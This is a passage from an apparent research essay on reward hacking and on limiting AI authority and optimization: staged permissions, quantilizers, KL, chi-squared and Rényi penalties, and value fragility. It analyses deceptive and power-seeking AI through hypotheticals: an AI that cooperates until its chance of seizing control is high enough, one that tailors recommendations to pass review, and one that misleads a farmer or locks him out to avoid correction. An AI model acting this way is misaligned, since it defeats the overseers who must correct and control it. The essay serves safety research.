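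The theorem shows that such a reward exists but doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes deliberately constructing such rewards by adding a bonus to just three transitions, each an action taken in a particular state. The optimal policies for these rewards ranked between the 12th and 19th percentiles of true performance, while the policy used for comparison ranked at the 40th. For ordinary language reward models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that test-set accuracy was related to regret, but models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret.

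The reasoning behind the 2e limit on regret gives a rough idea of what a low average error can guarantee. Suppose the average error on the training data is ε, and neither the AI nor the best possible policy gets into any situation more than k times as often as it appears in that data. The average error over what each of them does is then at most kε, so regret is at most 2kε. If ε is 0.001 and k is 10, the AI loses at most 2% of the reward's range. If k is 1,000, the limit exceeds the whole range and guarantees nothing. When new authority leads to situations that never appeared in the data, no value of k is large enough.

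### Extending authority in steps

An obvious remedy is to add authority gradually and stop when results get worse. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting changes for a person to apply, up to merging and deploying code unattended. An agent earns each level separately for each class of tasks by meeting set standards of evidence, and it loses the level automatically if later results fall below those standards. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly lets an agent keep authority only while current evidence supports it.

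Small steps limit the damage when progress on the true goal changes smoothly with authority. If each added unit of authority is worth at most L less than the one before, the loss from a step of size h that goes past the best point is at most Lh²/2. Halving the step cuts this maximum loss to a quarter. But smaller losses are harder to detect when results vary for other reasons. The number of observations needed rises with the inverse square of the loss, so detecting a loss a quarter the size takes about 16 times as many.

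This calculation fails if behavior changes suddenly, as it did in four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases. It also fails if the harm appears only after the next step, or if nobody can undo it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore makes the ability to return to a safe state a condition for wider authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would grant standing permission, based partly on an agent's reputation, only for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. In areas such as healthcare, permissions would have to vary with the risk.

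The city can learn much more by giving the AI a little of a new kind of authority than by giving it a lot more of a kind it already has. An AI that has scheduled beds in ten hospitals has shown little about how it would handle admissions. If the city gives it control of admissions in one ward, a sincere AI whose objective is to reduce deaths in hospital will start turning away dying patients there. This does terrible harm to those patients, and doctors should be ready to overrule the AI, but the city discovers the problem before the AI controls every ward.

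Expanding authority one ward at a time works less well for an AI whose best plan changes with its total power. Suppose cooperation gets the AI 30% of what it wants, its utility is linear, and each added ward raises its chance of successfully taking control by five percentage points. It cooperates through the first six steps. At the seventh, it has a 35% chance of defeating the city's attempt to withdraw its authority, so it tries to take control. No single ward would have revealed the problem, and smaller steps would only have lengthened the record of cooperation.

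Authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 44 of the 695 cases it collected as overextension, in which permission granted for one purpose gradually spreads to others. In 16 of these, agents with little autonomy disclosed material their permission didn't cover. In the other 28, more autonomous agents carried old permissions into new activities. A plan to extend authority in steps has to account for this unplanned growth too.

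### Letting an AI choose before it can act

People can also see what an AI would do with new authority by letting it recommend actions that someone else carries out. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help run scientific computing jobs. The agents can freely read files and edit the user's own working folders, but a person must approve every job they submit. The developers would let an agent resubmit a repaired job on its own only after evidence showed that it could do so reliably without correction. This evidence is unusually relevant because people have watched the agent propose the same action it would later take alone.

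In the hospital, the AI could recommend whom to admit while doctors made the decisions. A sincere AI that wrongly favored turning away dying patients would probably recommend doing so, and the doctors would reject the recommendation before anyone was hurt. But an AI that plans ahead might recommend only what the doctors would accept, since a rejected recommendation achieves nothing. Once it no longer needed their approval, it could start turning dying patients away.

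Approval can also become a formality. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, draws on a distinction in economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. An AI that chooses which options managers see and how to describe them may gain real authority even though the managers still approve every decision. A city that believed it was running a harmless trial could already have given the AI considerable power.

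A full simulation avoids this problem, because the AI can control an imaginary hospital without affecting a real one. But a simulation contains only the options its builders thought of and any they left open by accident, like the software service that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board. Models may also behave differently if they treat the simulation as a game.

### Examining the objective and limiting its error

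Developers could examine how the AI ranks options it doesn't have yet. If one plan in a million is disastrous, checking 10,000 plans at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Asking the AI which plan it would choose could find the same plan at once, if the AI answers honestly, because it is already looking for the plan with the highest proxy score.

The answer helps only if the AI would do what it says and people can recognize a bad plan. Even a sincere AI may answer wrongly about distant possibilities, and as it becomes more capable it may discover plans it couldn't have described earlier. Developers can test some preferences indirectly, as Højmark and colleagues did by changing what models believed about their grader, but they have to suspect a particular preference before they can design such a test.

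The remaining approach is to limit the proxy's largest error over the new options, which would limit regret regardless of how the AI did in earlier trials. Developers usually know less than this. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes only that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy, such as typical human driving, produces. It counts an optimized policy as reward hacking if that policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this with a method of preparing for the worst reward consistent with that correlation.

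Such methods need a base policy that covers the new authority. Doctors have made admissions decisions for generations, so the city could measure how well the AI's objective correlates with good outcomes under their usual practice. It could not do the same for an AI running every hospital in the city at once, because no usual practice exists for that.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that when their stopping rule first applies, optimizing further would almost surely lower only one of the possible true rewards and would raise most of the others. A developer who stops there usually gives up a real gain to avoid an unlikely loss. This caution makes sense when the loss would be catastrophic, but it is a poor rule for low-stakes tasks.

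### What developers say they will do

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which describes the values the company wants the model to have and plays a direct part in its training. In it, Anthropic says it expects to let AIs do more on their own as its trust in them grows, but it considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. The company also warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document.

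The distinction between revocable and irrevocable power is sound, because extending an AI's power step by step depends on being able to reverse a step. Whether growing trust is a good guide to how much power to grant depends on what produces that trust. Years of good conduct in familiar work should make Anthropic more confident about Claude in that work, but they can't distinguish an aligned Claude from one whose values differ only in situations nobody has examined.

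Anthropic hopes that values will carry over better than rules, and wants models to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Rules can't cover options their writers never imagined, so broad principles have an advantage when an AI gains new kinds of authority. But training also teaches those principles through familiar cases, and an AI could learn a version of "benefit patients" that matches the intended one only in those cases.

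Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes more specific proposals in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a halt to AI development but proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and the delay could grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can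 keep up.

Letting a model help build its successor gives it much more authority, and the decision is hard to reverse if the model passes on a flaw. A two-week wait could be enough to catch some problems, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so within days of starting. But what evaluators do during the wait matters more than its length. They would learn more by having the model propose changes to its successor, and examining those changes before anyone uses them, than by watching it do ordinary coding for 14 days. Embedded evaluators could be especially useful here, since Amodei wants them to have access similar to that of employees.

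Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough. He agrees that in practice safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. A good safety record with current models can't settle his disagreement with Amodei, because both would expect one.

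## Ways to make an agent optimize less hard

Restricting an AI's authority removes some of its options. Developers can also leave the options in place and make the AI search less hard for one with a high proxy score. To do that safely, they need to know roughly where the proxy is accurate. Most methods infer this from a base policy, assuming the proxy's designer had ordinary behavior in mind.

### Choosing at random from the better options

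In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an AI called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions of a base policy by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the base policy would choose it. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action the base policy ever takes.

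The table shows the effect of this on the farm. The AI still values every centimeter of water at $1,000, and the valve can deliver up to 40 centimeters. Local farmers usually give their fields between 4 and 12 centimeters, with every depth in that range equally likely. In the last column, somebody also leaves a valve fully open one week in 1,000. Harvests are in thousands of dollars.

| How the AI chooses | Average harvest, no accidents | Average harvest, with accidents |
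|---|---|---|
| As the farmers do (q = 1) | 4.53 | 4.49 |
| q = 0.5 | 4.93 | 4.84 |
| q = 0.1 | 4.87 | 4.42 |
| q = 0.01 | 4.81 | 0.33 |
| Highest score the valve allows | −40 | −40 |

Without accidents, every quantilizer in the table does better than the farmers, even though its objective is badly wrong at high depths. With accidents, the AI ranks the flooded weeks above all others. These are only a thousandth of the farmers' weeks, but they make up a tenth of the top hundredth, so the AI with q = 0.01 floods the fields one week in ten.

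That hundredfold increase is the most that q = 0.01 allows. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and let h(a) be the harm the action does that the proxy misses, which is never negative. Keeping only the top fraction q raises the probability of any remaining action to at most D(a)/q, so

expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy

The limit holds no matter how wrong the proxy is, because in the worst case all the harmful actions are in the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm low in this sense. Picking the best of n samples from the base policy gives a similar guarantee, since it makes any action at most n times as likely.

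A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can turn a small risk into a large one by multiplying it by 100. If hospital managers make a disastrous decision once in 100,000 decisions, the quantilizer might make one in 1,000. If it makes 1,000 decisions a day, it could then cause about one disaster a day.

Repetition causes a different problem when harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a patient dies only if the AI falsifies a record, silences an alarm and cancels a check, and staff do each of these by mistake one time in 200. All three happen together about once in 8 million cases. An AI that quantilizes each choice separately can do each one up to 100 times as often, or half the time. It can then do all three in one case out of eight, a million times as often as staff do. Quantilizing once over complete plans for the year would restore the limit, making the combination at most 100 times as likely.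 But the AI would then be choosing from roughly the best hundredth of ordinary years, and would lose most of the benefit of choosing well each day.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the assumption that unmeasured effects are mostly harmful. If ordinary practice also has unmeasured benefits of any size, those benefits may be offsetting equally large unmeasured harms, and a quantilizer can lose the benefits while keeping the harms. In that case, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the possible harm is limited but the possible benefit isn't, the best guarantee always comes from either imitation or full optimization, not from anything between them.

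Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the base policy. In one, the proxy was how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and an AI that maximized this made the robot fall over. Quantilizers beat the maximizing AI on all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

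A quantilizer might also build a more powerful AI that has no such limits. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing over to a maximizer would be bizarre under the base policy. That depends on what people ordinarily do, and many organizations now routinely hand work to AI agents. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself.

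### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Developers of language models mostly rely on the KL penalty, in which β sets how strongly a policy is penalized for departing from the base policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the base probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(M/β), where M is the answer's score. With β = 1, if one answer scores 3 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 20.

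The penalty works well when errors are mild. If the true goal and the error are independent and both normal with variance 1, optimizing under the penalty raises the true goal by 1/β at a divergence of 1/β². Halving β doubles the gain, however small β already is. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the true goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true goal has no upper limit, it rises without limit as developers relax the penalty.

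A KL penalty can fail completely when scores have heavy tails. A quantilizer limits how many times more likely any action becomes, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that increase, so even an enormous increase adds little to the divergence if the action remains rare. Suppose a policy raises its average score by about 10 by giving answers that score x with probability 10/x. The table shows the KL divergence when a fraction 1/x³ of ordinary answers score at least x (a power law), and when a fraction e^(−x) do.

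| Score x | How often the policy uses such answers | KL cost, power law | KL cost, exponential tail | Rényi cost (order 2), power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Under the power law, the policy diverges less from the base policy the more extreme its answers are. This is the idea behind Kwa and colleagues' theorem that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the base policy. If the heavy tail comes from errors and the true goal has a light tail, such a policy does almost no better on that goal than the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

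The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow, which could still improve performance on the true goal. They are more pessimistic if developers hold the divergence at a fixed value. Training can then raise the score by making rare hacks more extreme, and offset the added divergence by letting ordinary answers get worse.

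They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for tens of thousands of sampled texts mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for texts with extreme scores, but producing the best one they found 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out others that would raise the score much more for the same divergence. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the catastrophe, but an AI that trades stocks would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

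Since then, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has proposed replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. In the last column of the table, Rényi divergence rises where KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The paper proves that using Rényi divergence keeps the average proxy score finite for a class of heavy tails that fall faster than any power law. The average also stays finite for the power law in the table, because that power law has finite variance. In the paper's experiments, including attacks on a reward model, Rényi divergence kept proxy and true reward closer together than a KL penalty did. At the extreme of the Rényi family, the divergence depends only on the largest increase in probability, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits.

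A better penalty doesn't help if the base policy is unreliable. A language model's base policy is a predictor of human text, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL limit may not control an advanced agent when its base policy only predicts a trusted one. A good predictor is unsure what a careful person would do in a strange situation, so it gives some probability to things that person would never do. An agent that can bring about strange situations can therefore misbehave with little penalty. Today's systems are too weak to show the failure exactly, but Cohen and colleagues found some evidence that it matters in practice when they fine-tuned a language model. They propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which is so far only theoretical.

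### Penalizing where the agent ends up

An agent can stay close to the base policy in every action and still end up in situations the base policy never reaches. For example, an AI that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than usual at each dose barely changes its actions, but after a day the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* therefore penalizes the agent for visiting different situations than the base policy does. It measures the difference by χ² divergence, which is the ratio of how often the agent visits a situation to how often the base policy does, averaged over the agent's visits, minus one.

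The paper proves a guarantee for a proxy whose correlation with the true goal is r under the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

gain in true goal ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed. An agent that spends all its time in the higher-scoring half of the base policy's situations visits them twice as often as the base policy does, so χ² is 1. Its proxy gain is 0.8, and the true goal must rise by at least 0.25. An agent that stays in the top-scoring hundredth has a proxy gain of 2.67 but a χ² of 99, so the true goal is no longer guaranteed to rise. The correlation would have to exceed 0.96 to restore that guarantee.

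The experiments reuse three settings from Pan and colleagues, although here the insulin proxy counts money and the true goal is health. The table shows scores on the true goal, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
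| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in every setting. The χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the possible gain over the base policy in the traffic and insulin settings, but only 11% in the epidemic setting. For the language model, the two kinds of penalty penalize the same thing, because the model gives one answer and stops.

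These results use the best strength for each penalty, and finding it required scores on the true goal. A developer who had such scores could train on them directly. The formula calculates a strength from r, which the developer still has to estimate.

### Preparing for every plausible goal

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes the same assumption about correlation but uses it differently. Its method considers every possible true goal that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, improves the policy for that goal, and repeats. If the base policy never visits some situation, the correlation places no limit on how bad that situation could be, so the agent learns to avoid it.

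The new method did much better in the worst cases. In the traffic setting, with scores scaled so that the base policy gets zero, it raised the worst-case score from −19,600 to −268. The earlier method scored so low because its policy occasionally entered situations that the base policy almost never does. But preparing a policy for the worst goal can lower its score when the real goal is an ordinary one. On the goal the traffic simulation actually used, the new method scored 12.7, compared with 16.9 for the earlier method. It also did worse on the actual goal with the language model, at 5.4 against 8.3, but somewhat better in the epidemic and insulin settings.

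The method also needs an assumed correlation. If the value is too low, the agent prepares for absurd goals, and if it is too high, the agent trusts the proxy too much. Values of 0.3 to 0.4 worked best in the two settings examined most closely, and the paper recommends starting with a moderate value when there is no better estimate.

A cheaper form of pessimism is to train several reward models and trust them less where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing rules for doing so are special cases of replacing an uncertain score r with

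−β log(average of e^(−r/β))

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. If two equally trusted models score an answer 1 and 5, the formula gives 2.8 when β is 10 and 1.7 when β is 1, and it approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The less the penalty holds the model to its base policy, the more weight the gloomier opinion gets.

Pessimism may even replace the KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on a suitably pessimistic reward avoided reward hacking without one. This matters because the penalty also restricts how much a model can learn, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. But disagreement among reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. If their training data never included a hospital that turns away dying patients, they may all rate such a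 hospital highly.

### Stopping early and limiting side effects

Overoptimization often begins after the early stages of training on human feedback, according to *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025). Developers can therefore save copies of the model during training and keep the one people judge best, since they can't use the training score to decide when to stop.

The only drawbacks of stopping training early are that it takes up judges' time and gives up any further gains that were possible. It protects much less well against an AI that plans, because such an AI keeps searching for high-scoring options after training ends.

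Impact penalties, which apply while an AI is working, subtract points for changing the world, usually compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose the farm normally gets 8 centimeters of water, and the AI's objective becomes x − k(x − 8)². The AI then chooses 8 + 1/(2k) centimeters, no matter how large the valve is. With k = 0.25, it chooses 10, the ideal amount. With k = 1, the penalty is too strong, and the AI chooses 8.5, which reduces the value of the harvest by $110 to $4,890. With k = 0.05, the penalty is too weak, and the AI chooses 18, which reduces the value by $3,200 to $1,800.

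Designers can penalize an AI for changing the world, but they may not know which changes to measure. In a hospital, a penalty that counts all changes equally would discourage curing a patient far more than falsifying a number in a report, because the cure changes much more. A penalty that counts only bad changes would require the list of goods that the designers couldn't complete in the first place. Designers could instead penalize changes in what the AI would be able to achieve if it had other goals, which directly targets the accumulation of power. Taylor suggested another approach, which MIRI calls targeted impact, where the quantilizer must have low impact only within a restricted domain and may have a large impact elsewhere.

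### Correcting the objective as the agent acts

All these methods keep the flawed objective and limit the damage it can do. People can also correct the objective, using what they learn as the AI gains more options.

Developers learn most from checking the cases the AI would seek out. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who can get expert judgments on only a few outputs before optimizing against an automated judge. In one version of its simplest setup, there are one good output and 100 bad ones, the base model produces a bad one with probability 0.001, and the judge overrates all the bad ones. Even after 71,000 expert judgments of ordinary outputs, there is a 95% probability that enough errors remain for hard optimization to exploit. If experts instead examine outputs that an optimized model might favor, about 1,500 judgments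 are enough to find every error with 95% probability.

Envelope sampling draws outputs mainly from a model already optimized against the judge, and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. It assumes that the judge is not too far from the experts' view, an assumption developers usually can't verify. In experiments with doctors' notes and with flattery, correcting the judge on these samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it on ordinary samples did not. In the hospital example, doctors would assess the admissions plans the AI ranks highest before it can carry them out.

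Repeated correction can also work without an accurate objective. Suppose the farm's AI may change the depth by at most 2 centimeters a season, and after each change the farmer measures what one more centimeter is worth and gives the AI that figure. The figure falls from $1,000 to $800, then to $600, and reaches zero at 10 centimeters. The AI stops there even though the valve could deliver 40. Each objective the AI had along the way was wrong about the value of 40 centimeters, but this did no harm because the farmer replaced it before the AI got that far.

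The arrangement depends on the AI accepting the next correction. At 8 centimeters, it values each further centimeter at $200. If it expects the farmer to lower that value to zero at 10 centimeters, then by its present objective it will lose 30 centimeters, worth $6,000. An AI that plans ahead therefore has a reason to mislead the farmer about the harvest or lock him out of the controls. More power makes both easier, so correction may stop working around when the farmer needs it most.

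One proposed remedy, called an assistance game, is to make the AI uncertain about what people want and have it treat their corrections as evidence. Suppose the hospital AI assigns a new discharge rule a 60% chance of being worth 6 to the city and a 40% chance of being worth -4, and the board knows whether the rule is good. Acting alone is worth 2.0 on average and asking the board first is worth 3.6, so the AI has reason to let the board refuse. But if the AI becomes 99.9% sure that the rule is good, asking adds only 0.004, and a slight delay is enough reason not to ask. If it is confident and wrong, it acts like any other AI optimizing a flawed proxy.

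*Embedded Agency* describes how an AI that learns its goal from people might change those people, for instance by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug. The survey suggests that it helps to get feedback about a situation from outside it, so that whatever corrupts the situation doesn't also corrupt the feedback. In the hospital, this would mean auditors whom the AI doesn't pay and who get their figures from the wards. Something other than the AI's objective has to protect the auditors' independence, so the AI's authority still needs limits.

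### Whether limited agents are worse, and whether they can compete

Optimizing less makes an agent do a worse job only while the proxy still favors the right option, as it does on the farm up to 10 centimeters. Beyond that point, extra optimization makes the true outcome worse. In *Correlated Proxies*, the agents with no penalty had the worst true scores in every setting.

The objection is much stronger for tasks that call for something extraordinary. If ordinary researchers would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and it may then do a billion times the harm that ordinary researchers do. Quantilizing is only useful when good options are considerably more common in the base policy than disastrous ones. The essay *when to use quantilization* likewise restricts it to tasks where doing somewhat better than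 a person is enough. Under Goldilocks' law, some amount of optimization is better than none, but that amount may be far too little to find a cure.

Competition is a harder problem because a company that loosens its AI's limit gets the benefit but may not bear the harm. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed and the company loosens the limit from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001. The average score rises from 2.7 to 3.4 standard deviations, while the ceiling on expected harm rises tenfold. The company sees the higher score every day, but the harm may be rare or fall on other people. *Embedded Agency* warns that loosening such a limit can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

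Companies adopt limits that improve what they sell. The KL penalty became standard because language models trained without one produce text that customers would not pay for. The robust traffic policy, however, scores a quarter lower on the actual goal in exchange for protection against goals that may never apply. A company would have little commercial reason to choose it unless customers, insurers or the law penalized the company for the risk, and a rival that skipped the protection would look better in every ordinary test.

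## When more power leaves an AI no worse

A company that skips a costly limit on its AI may believe the limit prevents no harm. An AI with a nearly right objective might do nearly as well with great power as with little. It might also pursue its objective too weakly for the error to matter, or become capable enough to understand what people meant.

### How fragile values are

Much of the worry about great power goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals steering it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. In his view, losing one part of human values can be enough to cause this: "A single blow and all value shatters." Without boredom, a mind might replay one perfect experience forever. Without a wish for contact with reality, people might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions.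 If the goals gave no weight to consciousness, the future might contain nobody to enjoy it.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith looks for a formal argument for the fragility claim, and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart. If the true goal and a slightly wrong one are unrelated across the huge set of options that extreme optimization searches, the option that scores highest on the wrong goal is worth no more, on average, than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless to people. Carlsmith doesn't find this conclusive, because it doesn't explain when and why the two goals diverge. Since regret can't exceed twice the objective's largest error, the fragility claim can hold only if the errors become large somewhere within the AI's reach.

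In Carlsmith's more careful version, if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will by default be worth little to the other. There are exceptions. Someone who wants at least one paperclip would be delighted with the future created by an agent that wants as many as possible, though that agent would not be delighted with a future containing just one. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would have little objection to a universe of paperclips.

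Carlsmith also doubts that real agents must optimize so intensely, since a powerful agent might not be maximizing any single quantity. He thinks the usual example, an AI that wants only paperclips, biases the discussion because its values are nothing like people's, so even a mild pursuit of them produces little that people want. A fairer example would be an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly wrong idea of each. It is much less clear how hard this AI would have to optimize before it behaved very differently from an AI with the right ideas.

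Suppose the hospital AI takes honesty to mean never stating a falsehood, while its managers mean never misleading anyone. If the AI only tells visitors where the wards are, the difference hardly matters. If it writes everything the board reads, it can mislead the board by choosing which truths to report. But it has no reason to do this unless a misled board would give it something it wants. The slightly wrong idea of honesty does little harm by itself, but it no longer protects the board if another part of the AI's objective is wrong.

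### Small errors and missing parts

Yudkowsky's examples each remove a whole component of human values. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that they show little about smaller errors. A face without a nose stops looking like a normal face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but AIs that learn from photographs rarely do. Grace thinks leaving out boredom is a similar mistake that a person might make when writing down human values from memory.

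A small model illustrates the difference. Suppose an AI divides a budget between two goods, x and y, and maximizes √x + w√y. The square roots give each good diminishing returns, and the correct value of w is 1. The table shows how well people do, as a share of the best possible result, under two assumptions about what they want.

| The AI's weight on the second good | People want √x + √y | People's welfare is the smaller of x and y |
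|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 2% |
| 0 | 71% | 0% |

These shares are the same for every budget. A larger budget therefore makes people better off except when the AI ignores a good they can't do without. Even with a weight of 0.1, people who need both goods would gain from a larger budget, though the AI would need about 50 times the budget of an aligned AI to do as well for them.

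Small errors stay small here partly because the AI is right about diminishing returns. If it maximized x + wy instead, it would spend the whole budget on the first good even if w were 0.999. Grace's objection is therefore strongest if an AI learns how the value of each good changes with its amount, as well as roughly how much each good matters.

The comparison with faces also has a weakness. A face generator produces images like those in its training data, rather than searching all possible images for the one its network would rate most face-like. Optimizing against a reward model does involve such a search, and in Gao and colleagues' experiment the top answer it found to a riddle about a sponge was a remark about potholes. Grace also accepts that training might produce an AI that only pretends to have the right values, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

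### Whether a human ruler would pass the same test

People's values differ too. Grace argues that an AI whose values fall within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than a stranger in charge of the future. But Carlsmith points out that the fragility argument sets no minimum size for a dangerous difference in values, so it seems to imply that any other person would also be a bad ruler. For example, some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome the pleasant illusions or the endlessly repeated experience that Yudkowsky considers worthless.

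Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split toward opposite ends of the map. Under nearly all of them, charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, one might lead to a universe full of rats on heroin, and another to everyone singing hymns forever. Even utilitarians who think in similar ways can disagree this much. Some seek as much bliss as possible, while others prefer an empty universe because nobody in it suffers. If the argument applied without limits, people would have to distrust even their future selves, since a book or a love affair might change their values slightly.

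Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. One could avoid it by supposing that people would come to agree if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. One could also suppose that people's selfish wants have a limit, beyond which they would use their power for others, but then an AI's wants might have a limit too.

The human parallel counts against the claim that any difference in values, however small, leads to disaster. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer, although their values differ. If so, some differences are small enough to be safe. The parallel doesn't fully refute the claim, because nobody has ever held that much power. What remains of the argument also applies to people, since a person who used an obedient AI to take control of the future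 could push slightly wrong values to extremes.

Anyone judging an AI as a ruler should therefore compare it with a real person who has the same power, not with a perfect ruler. The person has the advantage of a body, a way of thinking and an upbringing like other people's. The AI may have more evidence about what people want, and Grace thinks developers could make its training more accurate than the process by which people learn their values. Even if the AI came out better in this comparison, that would not be a good reason to give it unchecked power, because people don't normally trust one another with such power either.

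Carlsmith concludes that alignment is partly a problem of the balance of power. Societies have never depended on everyone having identical values. They also rely on checks and balances, which a very powerful AI could upset. Having many AIs instead of one would not necessarily help, because an AI that wanted staples and another that wanted thumbtacks might strike a bargain that left people out.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that if adding powerful agents with different values always made a person worse off, ordinary population growth would too. The commenter doubts that people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion, even though each would have a larger share of the power. More people also means more trade and inventions. Another commenter replied that ordinary people share many concerns and mostly keep to norms even when nobody is watching, and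 that a growing population of people who would betray anyone whenever it benefited them would be much more alarming. Both points concern a world in which nobody can override everyone else. They suggest that total power can grow a great deal without harm if no single holder of power can do without the others.

### Objectives that don't reward extremes

Some objectives give an AI no reason to use more power because they concern only its own conduct, not an outcome. If the hospital AI has a rule never to falsify a record, it can follow that rule perfectly whether it is a scheduler or the head of the city's health system. But if its objective is to minimize the number of false records, it has a reason to take over every office that keeps records. The rule may still have gaps, but the AI has no reason to look for them unless it has a goal that conflicts with the rule.

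Grace also argues that useful AIs may not maximize anything. Perfect maximization requires more computation than any physical system can do, so real agents only approach it to different degrees. A thermostat is near one end of this range, and a system that builds a mining empire to keep a room at exactly 68 degrees is near the other. An AI that runs a shop could plan and forecast like a good shopkeeper without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains. Buyers may prefer such an AI, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

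This preference protects the customer better than it protects other people. Grace expects companies to build AIs that are more agentic than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on others. The models that fixed prices in Andon Labs' simulations raised their own profits at the expense of shoppers without having to be perfect maximizers.

An AI with the wrong goals might also care a little about whether people achieve theirs. Suppose it has N units of resources. It gives 99% of its concern to the share of N that it spends on its own project, and 1% to how well people do. With y units, people get a fraction 1 − e^(−y) of everything they want. The AI then gives them resources until

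e^(−y) = 99/N

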